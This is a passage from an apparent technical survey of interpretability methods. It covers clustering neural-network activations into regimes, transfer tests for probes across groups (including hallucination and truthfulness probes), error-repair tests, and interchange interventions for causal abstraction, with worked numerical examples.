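The best result, 0.937, is close to the 0.946 of a probe trained on the labelled texts and above the 0.911 of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each activation as a sum of a few directions. Exemplar Partitioning also needs only about a thousandth as much data to build as the sparse autoencoder. Averages beat exemplars in every row, so an average is the better detector once the regions exist. The reasons for using exemplars have to do with building and comparing the regions.

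Rumbelow also trained linear classifiers to predict properties of a text, such as its topic or language, from the share of its tokens in each region. The classifiers reached 82% of the accuracy of a probe on the full activations with 203 regions, and 90.5% with 20,295. The regions a text's tokens fall in therefore retain most of the information that a linear probe can read from the activations. But each classifier was fitted across all regions rather than within one, and it predicts properties of the text, from which we can learn little about how the model processes it.

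The model may also behave differently on inputs in the same region. Rumbelow partitioned the activations for 1,176 harmful and 1,176 harmless requests. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, from layer 12 onwards, at least 98% of the harmful requests fell in regions that contained no harmless ones. But these regions also contained 75 of the 78 harmful requests that the model complied with. The regions show that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, but they don't show whether it will refuse.

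A region mostly collects activations that share their strongest feature. At a colour word, for example, the strongest feature might be the colour, followed by the language of the sentence and then the word's grammatical role. A coarse partition would have one region per colour, mixing French and English, and only a finer one would separate the languages. If the model switches mechanism according to a weak feature, a coarse partition will miss the switch, as k-means did in the toy example when $t$ had the largest values.

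### Recovering clusters that are known in advance

To test whether activations reveal regimes, it helps to know where the regimes ought to be. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, generated artificial data with 2, 5, 10 or 50 clusters. Each input $x$ has 20 coordinates. Ten of them indicate its cluster $c$, and the other ten determine the answer:

$$y=g_c(v_c\cdot x)+\varepsilon$$

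Each cluster has its own direction $v_c$ and curve $g_c$ (a cubic, a sine or a hyperbolic tangent), and $\varepsilon$ is a small amount of noise. The researchers trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on the inputs and answers, without cluster labels.

They then described each input by how much each hidden unit contributed to the output. If unit $j$ has activation $h_j(x)$ and output weight $a_j$, its share is

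$$p_j(x)=\frac{|a_j|\,h_j(x)}{\sum_{\ell}|a_\ell|\,h_\ell(x)}$$

where the sum runs over the units that matter appreciably. With two units, one with activation 3 and weight −2 and the other with activation 2 and weight 1, the shares are 75% and 25%. K-means grouped the inputs by these shares, with $k$ set to the true number of clusters.

Abedsoltan and colleagues fitted a separate Recursive Feature Machine to each group. This model predicts an answer from similar training examples and learns which directions of the input should count towards similarity. They compared these predictors with a single predictor fitted to all the data and with separate predictors fitted to the true clusters. They used 20,000 to 200,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, and averaged the results over three runs. The predictors for the k-means groups consistently beat the single predictor and did nearly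 as well as those fitted to the true clusters.

The single predictor performs poorly because it has to use the same set of directions everywhere. It can leave out most directions in the ten coordinates that determine the answer when there are two clusters, but none when there are 50, because every direction then matters in at least one cluster.

K-means on the raw inputs would probably have missed the clusters when there were five or more. The ten coordinates that determine the answer have a total variance of 10, while the differences between cluster centres contribute at most 1. K-means would therefore split the data along those ten coordinates, as it split along $t$ in the toy example. The network's activations contain information about which coordinates identify the cluster, and the shares let k-means use it.

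It is less clear how much the grouping itself improved the predictions, because each group's predictor also received the input stretched along the directions that the group's hidden units respond to. The single predictor received the input without this stretching. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not try the same procedure on random groups, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the network's features alone.

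The hidden units provide better evidence of separate mechanisms. In a related experiment with 50 clusters and 40 coordinates, Abedsoltan and colleagues checked whether each unit's weights lined up with the centre and predictive direction of a single cluster. Of the 3,332 units that mattered, 22% lined up closely (a score of at least 0.9 out of 1), compared with almost none when the weights pointed in random directions. On average, these units got 97% of their squared activation from their own cluster, compared with the 2% expected if they were equally active in every cluster. So at least among these units, different ones are active in different clusters. The other 78% may serve several clusters.

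The network's design also matters. With GELU units, which are smoother than the ReLU units in the main experiment, 75% of the units that mattered aligned with one cluster, but only 66% of their squared activation came from it.

### REALM

Real data have no known clusters to recover. *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) defines its clusters by which units of a network are on. A ReLU unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive; it then outputs that sum, and otherwise it outputs zero. When the on/off pattern is fixed, the whole network reduces to a linear function plus a constant, so each pattern marks a cell of the input space in which a linear model describes the network exactly.

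A deep network can have so many cells that some hold a single training example, so REALM first trains a smaller network to imitate it, a step called distillation. For tabular data, the original network, or teacher, has two hidden layers with 256 and 64 units. The smaller network, or student, has one hidden layer of 256 units and learns from a mixture of the teacher's outputs and the true answers.

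REALM then clusters the student's on/off patterns. Let $s_j(x)$ be 1 if unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and let $\mu_{k,j}$ be the corresponding entry of the centre of cluster $k$. With $n$ units, the distance from an input to the centre is

$$D_k(x)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[1+(\omega-1)s_j(x)\big]\big(s_j(x)-\mu_{k,j}\big)^2$$

where $\omega>1$ gives more weight to mismatches on units that are on. The routing formula turns these distances into weights that add up to one:

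$$\pi_k(x)=\frac{\exp(-\beta D_k(x))}{\sum_i \exp(-\beta D_i(x))}$$

Suppose an input is at distances of 0.10 and 0.12 from two clusters. With $\beta=1$, the nearer cluster gets a weight of 50.5%, so the input belongs to both almost equally. With $\beta=150$, it gets 95%. REALM starts with $\beta=1$ and raises it during clustering, to a maximum of 150 for tabular data, so that most inputs each end up in one cluster.

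Each cluster has a linear model $e_k$, and the prediction is the weighted average of the models' outputs, $\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,e_k(x)$. A separate linear classifier, the explanatory gate, predicts an input's cluster from its original features. A user can read the gate's weights to see why an input went to a cluster, and the weights of the cluster's model to see how that model made its prediction.

Cheng and colleagues tested REALM on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. The table below gives the results for the tabular datasets. The first two rows show the typical error (root mean squared error; lower is better), and the third shows a ranking score (higher is better, maximum 1). The single linear model is a linear regression in the first two rows and a logistic regression in the third.

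| Task | Clusters | Teacher | Student | REALM | Single linear model | Gate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bicycle rentals | 50 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 142.3 | 203.5 | 0.988 |
| House values in California | 150 | 0.515 | 0.525 | 0.608 | 0.830 | 0.738 |
| Type of forest | 30 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 0.937 | 1.000 |

The student is almost as accurate as the teacher, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from replacing the student with linear models. REALM closes 54% of the gap between the single linear model and the teacher on bicycle rentals, 70% on house values and 45% on forests. Its error is still 59% higher than the teacher's on rentals and 18% higher on house values.

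These scores compare predictions with the true answers, so they measure fidelity to the teacher only indirectly, but they do set a lower limit on the disagreement. If the teacher has a root-mean-square error of 89.5 rentals and REALM has one of 142.3, their predictions must differ by at least 52.8 in root mean square. They could differ by much more, because two models can make errors of similar size on different inputs. A linear model that differs this much from the teacher can't fully explain what the teacher computes.

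Cheng and colleagues also replaced each linear model with a constant, the average answer in its cluster. Performance fell on all six datasets, which shows that the linear models contribute more than the clusters alone. They then used the explanatory gate to route inputs and refitted the linear models to match. Performance fell by at most 1.6%, and it rose slightly on house values. The rise is surprising because the gate was poor at predicting the original house clusters. It suggests that the exact boundaries between clusters matter little for accuracy, and that good accuracy is therefore weak evidence for any particular boundaries.

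Models fitted in different clusters can have very different weights. For example, the weight on building age is +0.74 in one cluster of houses and −0.33 in another. The 150 clusters have only about 88 real training examples each on average, and weights fitted to so few examples can change sign by chance, so this difference doesn't establish that the network treats age in two ways. Repeating the analysis on random groups would show how often such sign changes happen by chance.

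Cheng and colleagues call their clusters regimes, but the on/off patterns belong to the distilled student. A student can match its teacher's outputs while computing them differently, so even a perfect description of the student's regimes may not apply to the teacher.

### NeuCEPT and networks with a planted mechanism

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, had already raised this objection to an earlier method that relied on a distilled model, and they clustered activations in the original network instead. They asked, for example, whether an image classifier that answers "goldfish" for both a single fish and a shoal uses the same mechanism in each case. They treat the mechanism as a hidden variable with a few possible values, each of which produces its own pattern of activations.

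NeuCEPT first looks for the critical neurons in each layer, which are the smallest set whose activations contain all the information the layer has about the output for the class in question. It then clusters the inputs of that class by the activations of these neurons alone. Vu and colleagues leave out the other neurons because a network may represent a pattern without using it for this class. Finding the exact set is computationally infeasible for a large network, so they use a statistical test that limits the share of neurons chosen wrongly. The clustering that follows has no such guarantee.

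The way Vu and colleagues tested the method is their more lasting contribution. Checking whether clusters match mechanisms requires a network with known mechanisms, so they tried to make one. They took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and trained it further to classify them only as even or odd. Because it could already recognise individual digits, they expected it to classify a digit as even by first recognising it as a 2 or a 4, for example. They call this approach prior-knowledge training. For comparison, they trained a second network on the even-or-odd task from random weights.

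The two networks gave similar answers, and explanations based on input features barely distinguished them. But activations in the last layer formed more distinct groups by digit in the network that had learned digits first. Vu and colleagues ran similar tests on a larger network using photographs, and report that NeuCEPT consistently detected the planted mechanisms.

A 2 and a 4 look different, so their activations may form separate groups in any network. The second network makes this test convincing because it received the same images, so the sharper groups in the first network must come from its training.

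The weakness is that the researchers inferred the planted mechanism from the network's training history without inspecting it directly, and further training can change a network. It is also debatable whether the digits are separate mechanisms. A network that identifies the digit and then looks up whether that digit is even might use the same mechanism for all ten, with a different intermediate value for each.

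### Why a better fit is not enough

The absolute value of $x$ is a simple example of the same ambiguity. It equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and $-x$ when $x$ is negative. No single straight line fits it well, but two lines, one on each side of zero, fit it perfectly. A researcher who judged by local fit would report two regimes.

Whether there are two depends on how the system computes the answer. A network with two ReLU units can use

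$$|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

Only the first unit is on for positive inputs and only the second for negative ones, so the system can reasonably be described as having two mechanisms. Another system might use the same computation for every input, squaring $x$ and taking the positive square root. Both systems give the same output for every input, so the local lines fit them equally well, and we can't distinguish the systems from their inputs and outputs alone.

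Local models can also fit well by chance, as they did for small groups in the toy example, because each one adds parameters. On the California houses, a single linear model has nine parameters (eight weights and a constant), so 150 of them have 1,350. A linear model with nine parameters, fitted to 88 values of pure noise, will appear to explain about a tenth of their variance. Tests on held-out data reveal such false improvements. They also show that using too many clusters increased REALM's error on bicycle rentals, which was 134.7 with 10 clusters and 142.3 with 50.

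Local classifiers can beat a single linear model on held-out data because of something other than the clustering. When a cluster in a tabular dataset is too small, REALM adds artificial examples labelled by the teacher, which the single linear model is not trained on. Abedsoltan and colleagues' local predictors had features from the network's weights. A baseline that divides the data randomly into groups of the same sizes would have the same additions, so if the learned clusters still do better on held-out data, the way they divide the inputs must be responsible.

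Even this comparison cannot establish that there are separate mechanisms. The table shows the mean squared error of the best-fitting straight lines for two functions, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and enough data to rule out chance.

| Function | One line | Two random halves, one line each | Split at zero, one line each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of $x$ | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| $x^2$ | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.006 |

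The function $x^2$ is smooth and has no boundary at zero, yet splitting the inputs there reduces the error by a factor of 16, and halving the width of the pieces again would reduce it by another 16. A split into compact regions will beat a random one on almost any curved function, because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. The improvement shows only that the function is not linear, which is true of almost every neural network.

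Distinguishing the two ways of computing an absolute value requires interfering with the computation. Ablating the first ReLU unit in one system changes the output only when $x$ is positive, while ablating the squaring step in the other disrupts the output for both positive and negative $x$.

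## Testing whether a classifier from one group works in another

A researcher can also apply each group's classifier to all the other groups. The scores from these transfer tests form a transfer matrix, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the score on group $j$ of a classifier trained on group $i$. Here is an invented example with three groups:

| Trained on | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
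|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The scores are AUROCs, the measure of ranking that Rumbelow used to test regions, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The diagonal holds each classifier's score on new examples from its own group. This score indicates how hard the task is in that group, so the fair comparison is between scores in the same column. The classifier from A scores 0.55 on C, 0.15 below C's own classifier. Comparing 0.55 with the 0.95 that A's classifier scores on A would exaggerate the failure, because C is harder for every classifier.

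A and B form a block, a set of groups whose classifiers work on each other's data. The matrix is asymmetric, since C's classifier does nearly as well on A as A's own does, but A's classifier is close to useless on C. This can happen when A contains two cues to the answer and C contains only one of them. A classifier trained on C has to use the cue that both groups contain, while one trained on A may rely on the cue that C lacks. Most of the circuit pairs that Rai and colleagues tested were asymmetric in this way.

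Some rows and columns in a matrix of transfer scores are higher simply because the data are better. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* reports such a matrix for classifiers trained on one rat's brain recordings and tested on another's. Sessions that were easier to classify also generalised better, and the two rats with the best scores had the most recorded units and the clearest signals.

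In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on seven datasets to predict from a language model's activations whether its answer was correct, then tested the probes across datasets. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes for three factual-recall datasets worked on one another's data, while those for biology and arithmetic mostly worked only on the dataset they were trained on. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the model represents correctness differently in different tasks.

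### Two kinds of hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that it can do so in two ways. A model asked where an obscure person was born may produce a plausible city that has little to do with the name, which they call an unassociated hallucination. If asked where Barack Obama was born, it may answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training data. Cheang and colleagues call this an associated hallucination and suspect that it comes from the same process as correct recall.

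They gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth, built from the public database Wikidata. They did not find the two types by clustering. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after, and $M$ is their average, it is

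$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

The divergence is 0 when blocking attention changes nothing and 1 when the two distributions have no answers in common. If there are only two possible answers and blocking attention lowers the probability of one from 90% to 50%, the divergence is 0.15. A wrong answer counted as an associated hallucination if its divergence exceeded the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination otherwise. For LLaMA, this gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

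The cut-off makes the two types less distinct than their labels suggest. Some correct answers must also fall below the average, but Cheang and colleagues kept all correct answers in one group. So an "unassociated" hallucination may depend on the name as much as many correct answers do.

To compare how the model processed the three groups, they intervened at each layer in three ways. They corrupted the activations at the name, blocked attention from the name to the last token of the prompt, and corrupted the activations at the last token. Each intervention had similar effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations and much weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations.

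Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention result follows largely from the labelling. They treat the other two interventions as independent support, but corrupting the name is only partly independent. Information from the name can reach the last token only through attention, so an answer that survives blocked attention will usually also survive a corrupted name. The last-token result is a better check. Some measurements made without interventions also agree with these results. In LLaMA's 25th layer, the last-token activations for different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated ones.

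The next step was to train detectors that separate one type of hallucination from correct answers. Each had 1,000 examples of either class for training and 200 of either for testing, and Cheang and colleagues averaged the AUROCs over five random splits. These are the results for LLaMA:

| Detector's input | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
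| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the person's Wikipedia article | 0.87 | 0.48 |

In Mistral, the last-token detector scored 0.92 and 0.63. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, rather than whether the answer is true. The page views support the claim about recall, because they detect unassociated hallucinations almost as well as the probes do, despite coming from outside the model. They also suggest that a person's obscurity is a confounder. Unassociated hallucinations made up 94% of answers about the least-viewed people and 34% about the most-viewed, so a probe could score well by detecting obscure names. Matching the groups by page views would show how much of the 0.93 remains.

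Each of these detectors was tested only on the type of hallucination it was trained on, so the results fill only the diagonal of a transfer matrix. Cheang and colleagues also trained detectors on a mixture, which lowered the score on unassociated hallucinations from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Part of that drop may be because the mixture had fewer unassociated examples.

Another experiment produced a full matrix by fine-tuning LLaMA to refuse questions that had led to one type of hallucination while still answering 1,000 questions it had got right. The table gives the share of 200 new questions of each type that the model refused.

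| Trained to refuse | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The first column shows a clear failure of transfer, since training on associated hallucinations produces far fewer refusals than training on unassociated ones. In the second column the shortfall is only five points, which could easily be chance with 200 questions. This still isn't successful transfer, because the model trained on unassociated hallucinations also refused 29.5% of the questions it should have answered, so it was no more likely to refuse an associated hallucination than a correct answer. Neither kind of training taught the model much about associated hallucinations, so the second column gives little evidence about whether the two types share a mechanism.

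### Repairing one type of failure

Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021) had earlier proposed fine-tuning on one type of failure and testing on the others to check whether groups of errors are meaningful, in *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*. Fine-tuning on some of the errors in a group should fix the rest if they share a cause, but it should not fix errors in another group that have a different cause. They also presented the idea at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, as *Gradient Clustering for Subtyping of Prediction Failures*.

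Let $S_{ij}$ be the accuracy on new errors of type $j$ after fine-tuning on type $i$. Every error starts at zero accuracy. Henn and colleagues define two scores for each type:

$$\text{Learnability}_i=S_{ii},\qquad \text{Independence}_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{j\neq i}\,(S_{ii}-S_{ij})$$

If all the errors belong to one class, a model could "repair" them by predicting that class for every image. To prevent this, the training data combined the errors with an equal number of images that the model already classified correctly, and training stopped if validation accuracy on such images fell below 90%.

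Their own method groups the errors by their gradients, as Michaud and colleagues later did with correct predictions. It compresses each gradient to ten numbers with a random projection and UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and then runs k-means. The number of clusters, between 3 and 10, is the one with the highest silhouette. Henn and colleagues compared this with other groupings on a network that classifies small images of colorectal tissue as benign or malignant:

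| Grouping of the errors | Learnability | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| False positives and false negatives | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Type of tissue | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Clusters of features | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Clusters of gradients | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Random groups have no independence, as expected. The split into false positives and false negatives has the highest independence, but it needs no clustering and reveals no mechanism. Its two scores are equal, so fine-tuning on one type of error fixed none of the other. This would happen if training only moved the threshold for "malignant", because raising the threshold corrects false positives but never false negatives. The gradient clusters also mostly separated these two kinds of error, so some of their independence probably has the same source. A more interesting result is that two clusters containing the same type of malignant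 tissue, but with different textures, were relatively independent of each other.

Gradient clusters also have an advantage built into the test. One small training step of size $\eta$ on an error with gradient $g_i$ changes the loss on another error by about

$$-\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$$

Training on one error tends to fix others with similar gradients, at least at the start of training. Henn and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped their method. This is not a flaw if the goal is to repair the model, but it makes high scores weaker evidence that the method has found separate causes.

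On a second task, finding catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts, gradient clusters scored 0.83 for learnability and 0.48 for independence. Clinicians' own categories scored 0.77 and 0.46, so the difference in independence is negligible. One cluster did recover a rare problem the clinicians knew about, catheters very close to the ultrasound probe.

Later researchers used the same test to validate clusters. *GIST* (2023) reports accuracies of 33% to 100% on the cluster used for retraining and 6% to 55% on the others. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models on 85% of one cluster of errors. On four datasets of images, text and Android apps, accuracy rose by an average of 67% to 87% on the rest of that cluster and by 16% to 32% on other clusters. Their conclusion that each cluster represents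 a unique fault goes too far, because they clustered the errors by features of the inputs, and training on an example usually helps most with examples that resemble it. A single fault spread over two very different sets of images could give the same numbers.

### Other reasons for failed transfer

Outside Henn and colleagues' experiment, many classifiers fail to transfer because the right threshold differs between groups. Suppose a probe scores negative examples in group A at 1 and 2 and positive examples at 3 and 4, so the threshold is set at 2.5. If all scores in group B are two points higher, the probe labels every example there positive and is right half the time. Its AUROC on B is still 1, because every positive example scores higher than every negative one. Reporting AUROC alongside accuracy, or refitting only the threshold on some examples from B, controls for this.

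A change in class balance has a similar effect. If 90% of the training examples are positive, a logistic-regression probe learns a constant about 2.2 ($\log 9$) higher than it would with balanced classes. It then assigns a 90% probability to an example whose evidence favours neither class. Accuracy is also misleading, because always answering "positive" is right 90% of the time in such a group and 10% of the time in one with the opposite balance. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving every group the same balance, as Cheang and colleagues did.

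The model may also represent the same variable differently in each group. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise true statements of five kinds, such as definitions and facts about fictional worlds. The probes transferred well between these kinds, but were barely better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

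They also told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as a lie, and trained a probe on these reversed labels. The probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its answers would have given 0.72, so it had learned a direction that still carried information about truth. A failed transfer therefore needs a closer look, because a score well below 0.5 is evidence that the two groups share something.

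When a probe trained on one group fails on another, the usual control is to train a probe on several groups together. Suppose one feature indicates the right answer in both A and B, and a second, stronger feature does so only in A. A probe trained on A will rely on the second feature and fail on B, while a probe trained on both will use the first. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) raised this possibility for hallucination probes that did not transfer. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets did well on each, including sycophantic lies, and concluded that the model has general truth directions that the separate probes missed.

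A probe trained jointly on several groups can do well without finding a direction they share, because activations have thousands of dimensions and the probe can add together several specialised directions. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their datasets did about as well as one made by adding up the weights of the seven separate probes, as one would expect if the directions were separate. A better control is to leave one group out of training and test on it. When they did this, scores dropped substantially. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had more success with a larger collection of datasets, reaching about 70% accuracy on new tasks, 14 points more than an earlier probe trained on a single dataset. There is probably some shared signal, but it is weaker than the specialised ones.

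Comparing the probes' weights doesn't settle the matter. Azizian and colleagues report that most of their probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. However, weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary are mostly noise and have almost no effect on predictions. Ying and colleagues therefore include the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

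Two probes with weights $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ on uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01 have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, which suggests that they nearly contradict each other. Their adjusted similarity is 0.83. The adjusted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the adjusted similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. It describes transfer well but does little to explain it.

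Finally, a group may have too few examples for its classifier to learn the right weights. To check for this, researchers can train on increasing amounts of data and see whether transfer keeps improving. They can also split a single group at random, train a classifier on each half and measure how much the two differ, much as Rai and colleagues compared circuits from separate halves. Every classifier should also have the same number of examples. *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures* used equal amounts of training and test data within and between conditions for its brain recordings.

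Small samples can also make groups look different when they are not. Korun (2026), in *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types*, compared three supposed types of hallucination in GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. The types came from the design of the prompts:

- Type 1 prompts were vague openings such as "For example", meant to let the model drift.
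- Type 2 prompts contained ambiguous words, meant to lead it to the wrong meaning.
- Type 3 prompts combined ideas in ways the model was unlikely to have seen.

Korun whitened GPT-2's activations, rescaling them to have equal variance along every principal component, and measured how closely each one pointed towards the nearest of 40 cluster centres. Type 2 scored higher on this measure than type 3 in all 20 runs, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight after correction for multiple comparisons. Types 1 and 2 differed significantly in three runs, and types 1 and 3 in only one. Korun treats types 1 and 2 as unresolved at this model size.

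Another measure separated types 1 and 3 in 65% of runs with 15 prompts per type, but in only 5% with 30. The problem did not show up in the 20 runs because they all used the same prompts and varied only the random choices in the generated text.

### Successful transfer without a shared mechanism

A classifier may work in two groups because both contain the same surface cue. In *HACK* (2025), hallucination probes trained in one prompt setting lost less than 5% of their performance in another, which the paper takes as a sign that they detect something fundamental about the hallucinations. But the model's uncertainty about its next word, or obscure names in both sets of questions, could produce the same result. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) checked for such a cue. Its probes for wrong answers transferred between many datasets, but a detector based only on the model's output scores achieved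 most of the same performance, so the transfer was poor evidence for a universal internal representation of truth.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested hallucination probes on text written by other models, and the scores were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the original model's text. The probes are probably responding to properties of the text or the facts in it rather than to how a particular model generated it.

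To control for a known cue, a researcher can match the groups on it, or test on examples where the cue and the label disagree. Above-chance transfer doesn't show that two groups share a representation. *Testing the generalization of neural representations* simulated brain recordings of two distinct representations 50 mm apart and found that a classifier for one would transfer significantly to the other in 70% of typical experiments. The paper instead compares the observed transfer with the transfer expected if the two representations were identical. For a neural network, the diagonal of the transfer matrix roughly estimates that expected transfer, if the groups have similar amounts of data and noise.

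Even if a probe detects the same variable in every group, the model may not use that variable. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by adding truth directions to its activations as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much this changed the difference in log-probability between a correct answer and a wrong one. The directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, or that it is only a sum of specific directions and the model's output depends on those.

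## Grouping inputs by what interventions do

To test whether a model uses a variable, an interchange intervention replaces an internal value with one the model computed on another input. Researchers can group inputs by the results of many such swaps instead of by similarity. Two inputs then belong together if swapping an internal value between them changes the model's answers as a hypothesis predicts, regardless of how similar the inputs look.

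### Swaps, graphs and cliques

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the interchange intervention with a network that adds three numbers, $x+y+z$. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x+y$, stores the result at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. To test this, one runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at $L$. One then runs it on a base input, say (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones. If $L$ holds $x+y$, the network should output $4+5+3=12$ instead of 6.

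Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the predicted answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)=H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

$P$ is a set of pairs, each with a base $b$ and a source $s$, and $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer to $b$ after the swap. $H$ is the hypothesis, written as a small program with a variable $V$ (in this case $x+y$), and $H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the program's answer to $b$ when $V$ takes its value from $s$.

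Intervening on a unit is a stricter test than probing it. Geiger and colleagues describe an adding network in which one unit holds exactly $x+y$ but has a weight of zero in the output. A probe reads the sum from that unit perfectly, yet swapping the unit's value never changes the answer.

An IIA near 1 supports the hypothesis and an IIA near chance counts against it, but values in between are hard to interpret. If the IIA is 0.7, the hypothesis might be right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or slightly wrong for all of them. Checking which inputs the swaps fail on can show which is the case.

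The toy model from the worked example copies $a$ when $r=0$ and $b$ when $r=1$. Suppose it stores $a$ in a separate location, and a researcher who doesn't know the rule guesses that this location holds the answer. If the guess were right, a swap would always produce the source's answer. It does so for 32 of the 56 ordered pairs of different inputs, an IIA of 57%.

The interchangeability graph has a vertex for each input and an edge between two inputs if the swap works in both directions. In the toy model, 12 of the 28 possible edges are present. A clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge, so the hypothesis holds for all swaps within it. The largest clique here consists of the four inputs with $r=0$, where the location holds the answer. This method finds the regime without using a distance between inputs, and adding the irrelevant feature $t$, which misled k-means, would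 not change the result.

Geiger and colleagues used such graphs to study networks that read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A fine-tuned version of Google's language model BERT answered 88% of the test examples correctly, and an older type of network answered 46% correctly. The hypotheses were that a network works out how corresponding parts of the sentences relate, such as the two object phrases, and uses this relation to answer. For each hypothesis and location, the researchers swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 correctly answered examples and looked for the largest clique. They report that almost every hypothesis held for a significant share of the examples in BERT, and that the cliques in the other network were much smaller. Probes found the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location in BERT,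 while swaps found it at only a few.

Clique size can overstate the evidence, though. If the hypothesis predicts that a swap will change nothing, the swap will succeed even at a location the network doesn't use. Geiger and colleagues therefore required each clique to contain at least one pair for which the hypothesis predicts a change. This is a weak safeguard, because the hypothesis may predict no change for all the other pairs.

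### Different hypotheses for different inputs

A clique is a group of inputs on which one hypothesis works. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) also assigned the remaining inputs to other hypotheses. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to add three numbers between 1 and 10 ($X$, $Y$ and $Z$), which it learned to do perfectly, and asked whether each layer holds a single number, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three.

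A network may spread such a quantity over many units, so they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for directions in activation space that carry it. If the rows of a matrix $R$ are these directions, at right angles to each other and scaled to length one, the swap replaces the base activation $h_b$ with

$$h_b+R^\top R\,(h_s-h_b)$$

For example, suppose the base activation is (1, 2), the source activation is (5, 0), and we swap only the component along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The result is (2, 3), whose entries add up to 5, as in the source, but differ by 1, as in the base. DAS trains $R$ to make the network's answers match the hypothesis, so the IIA is close to the highest possible for that hypothesis using directions at that location.

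Up to layer 4, each of the three numbers could be swapped separately with high accuracy, but by layer 11 only the full sum could be. In the layers between, every hypothesis except the full sum was partly right. Of the sums of two numbers, $X+Y$ fitted best, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and has no access to $Z$ when it processes $Y$. The full sum had perfect accuracy in every layer, but this shows only that the activations determine the answer, so Pîslar and colleagues call the full-sum hypothesis the trivial model.

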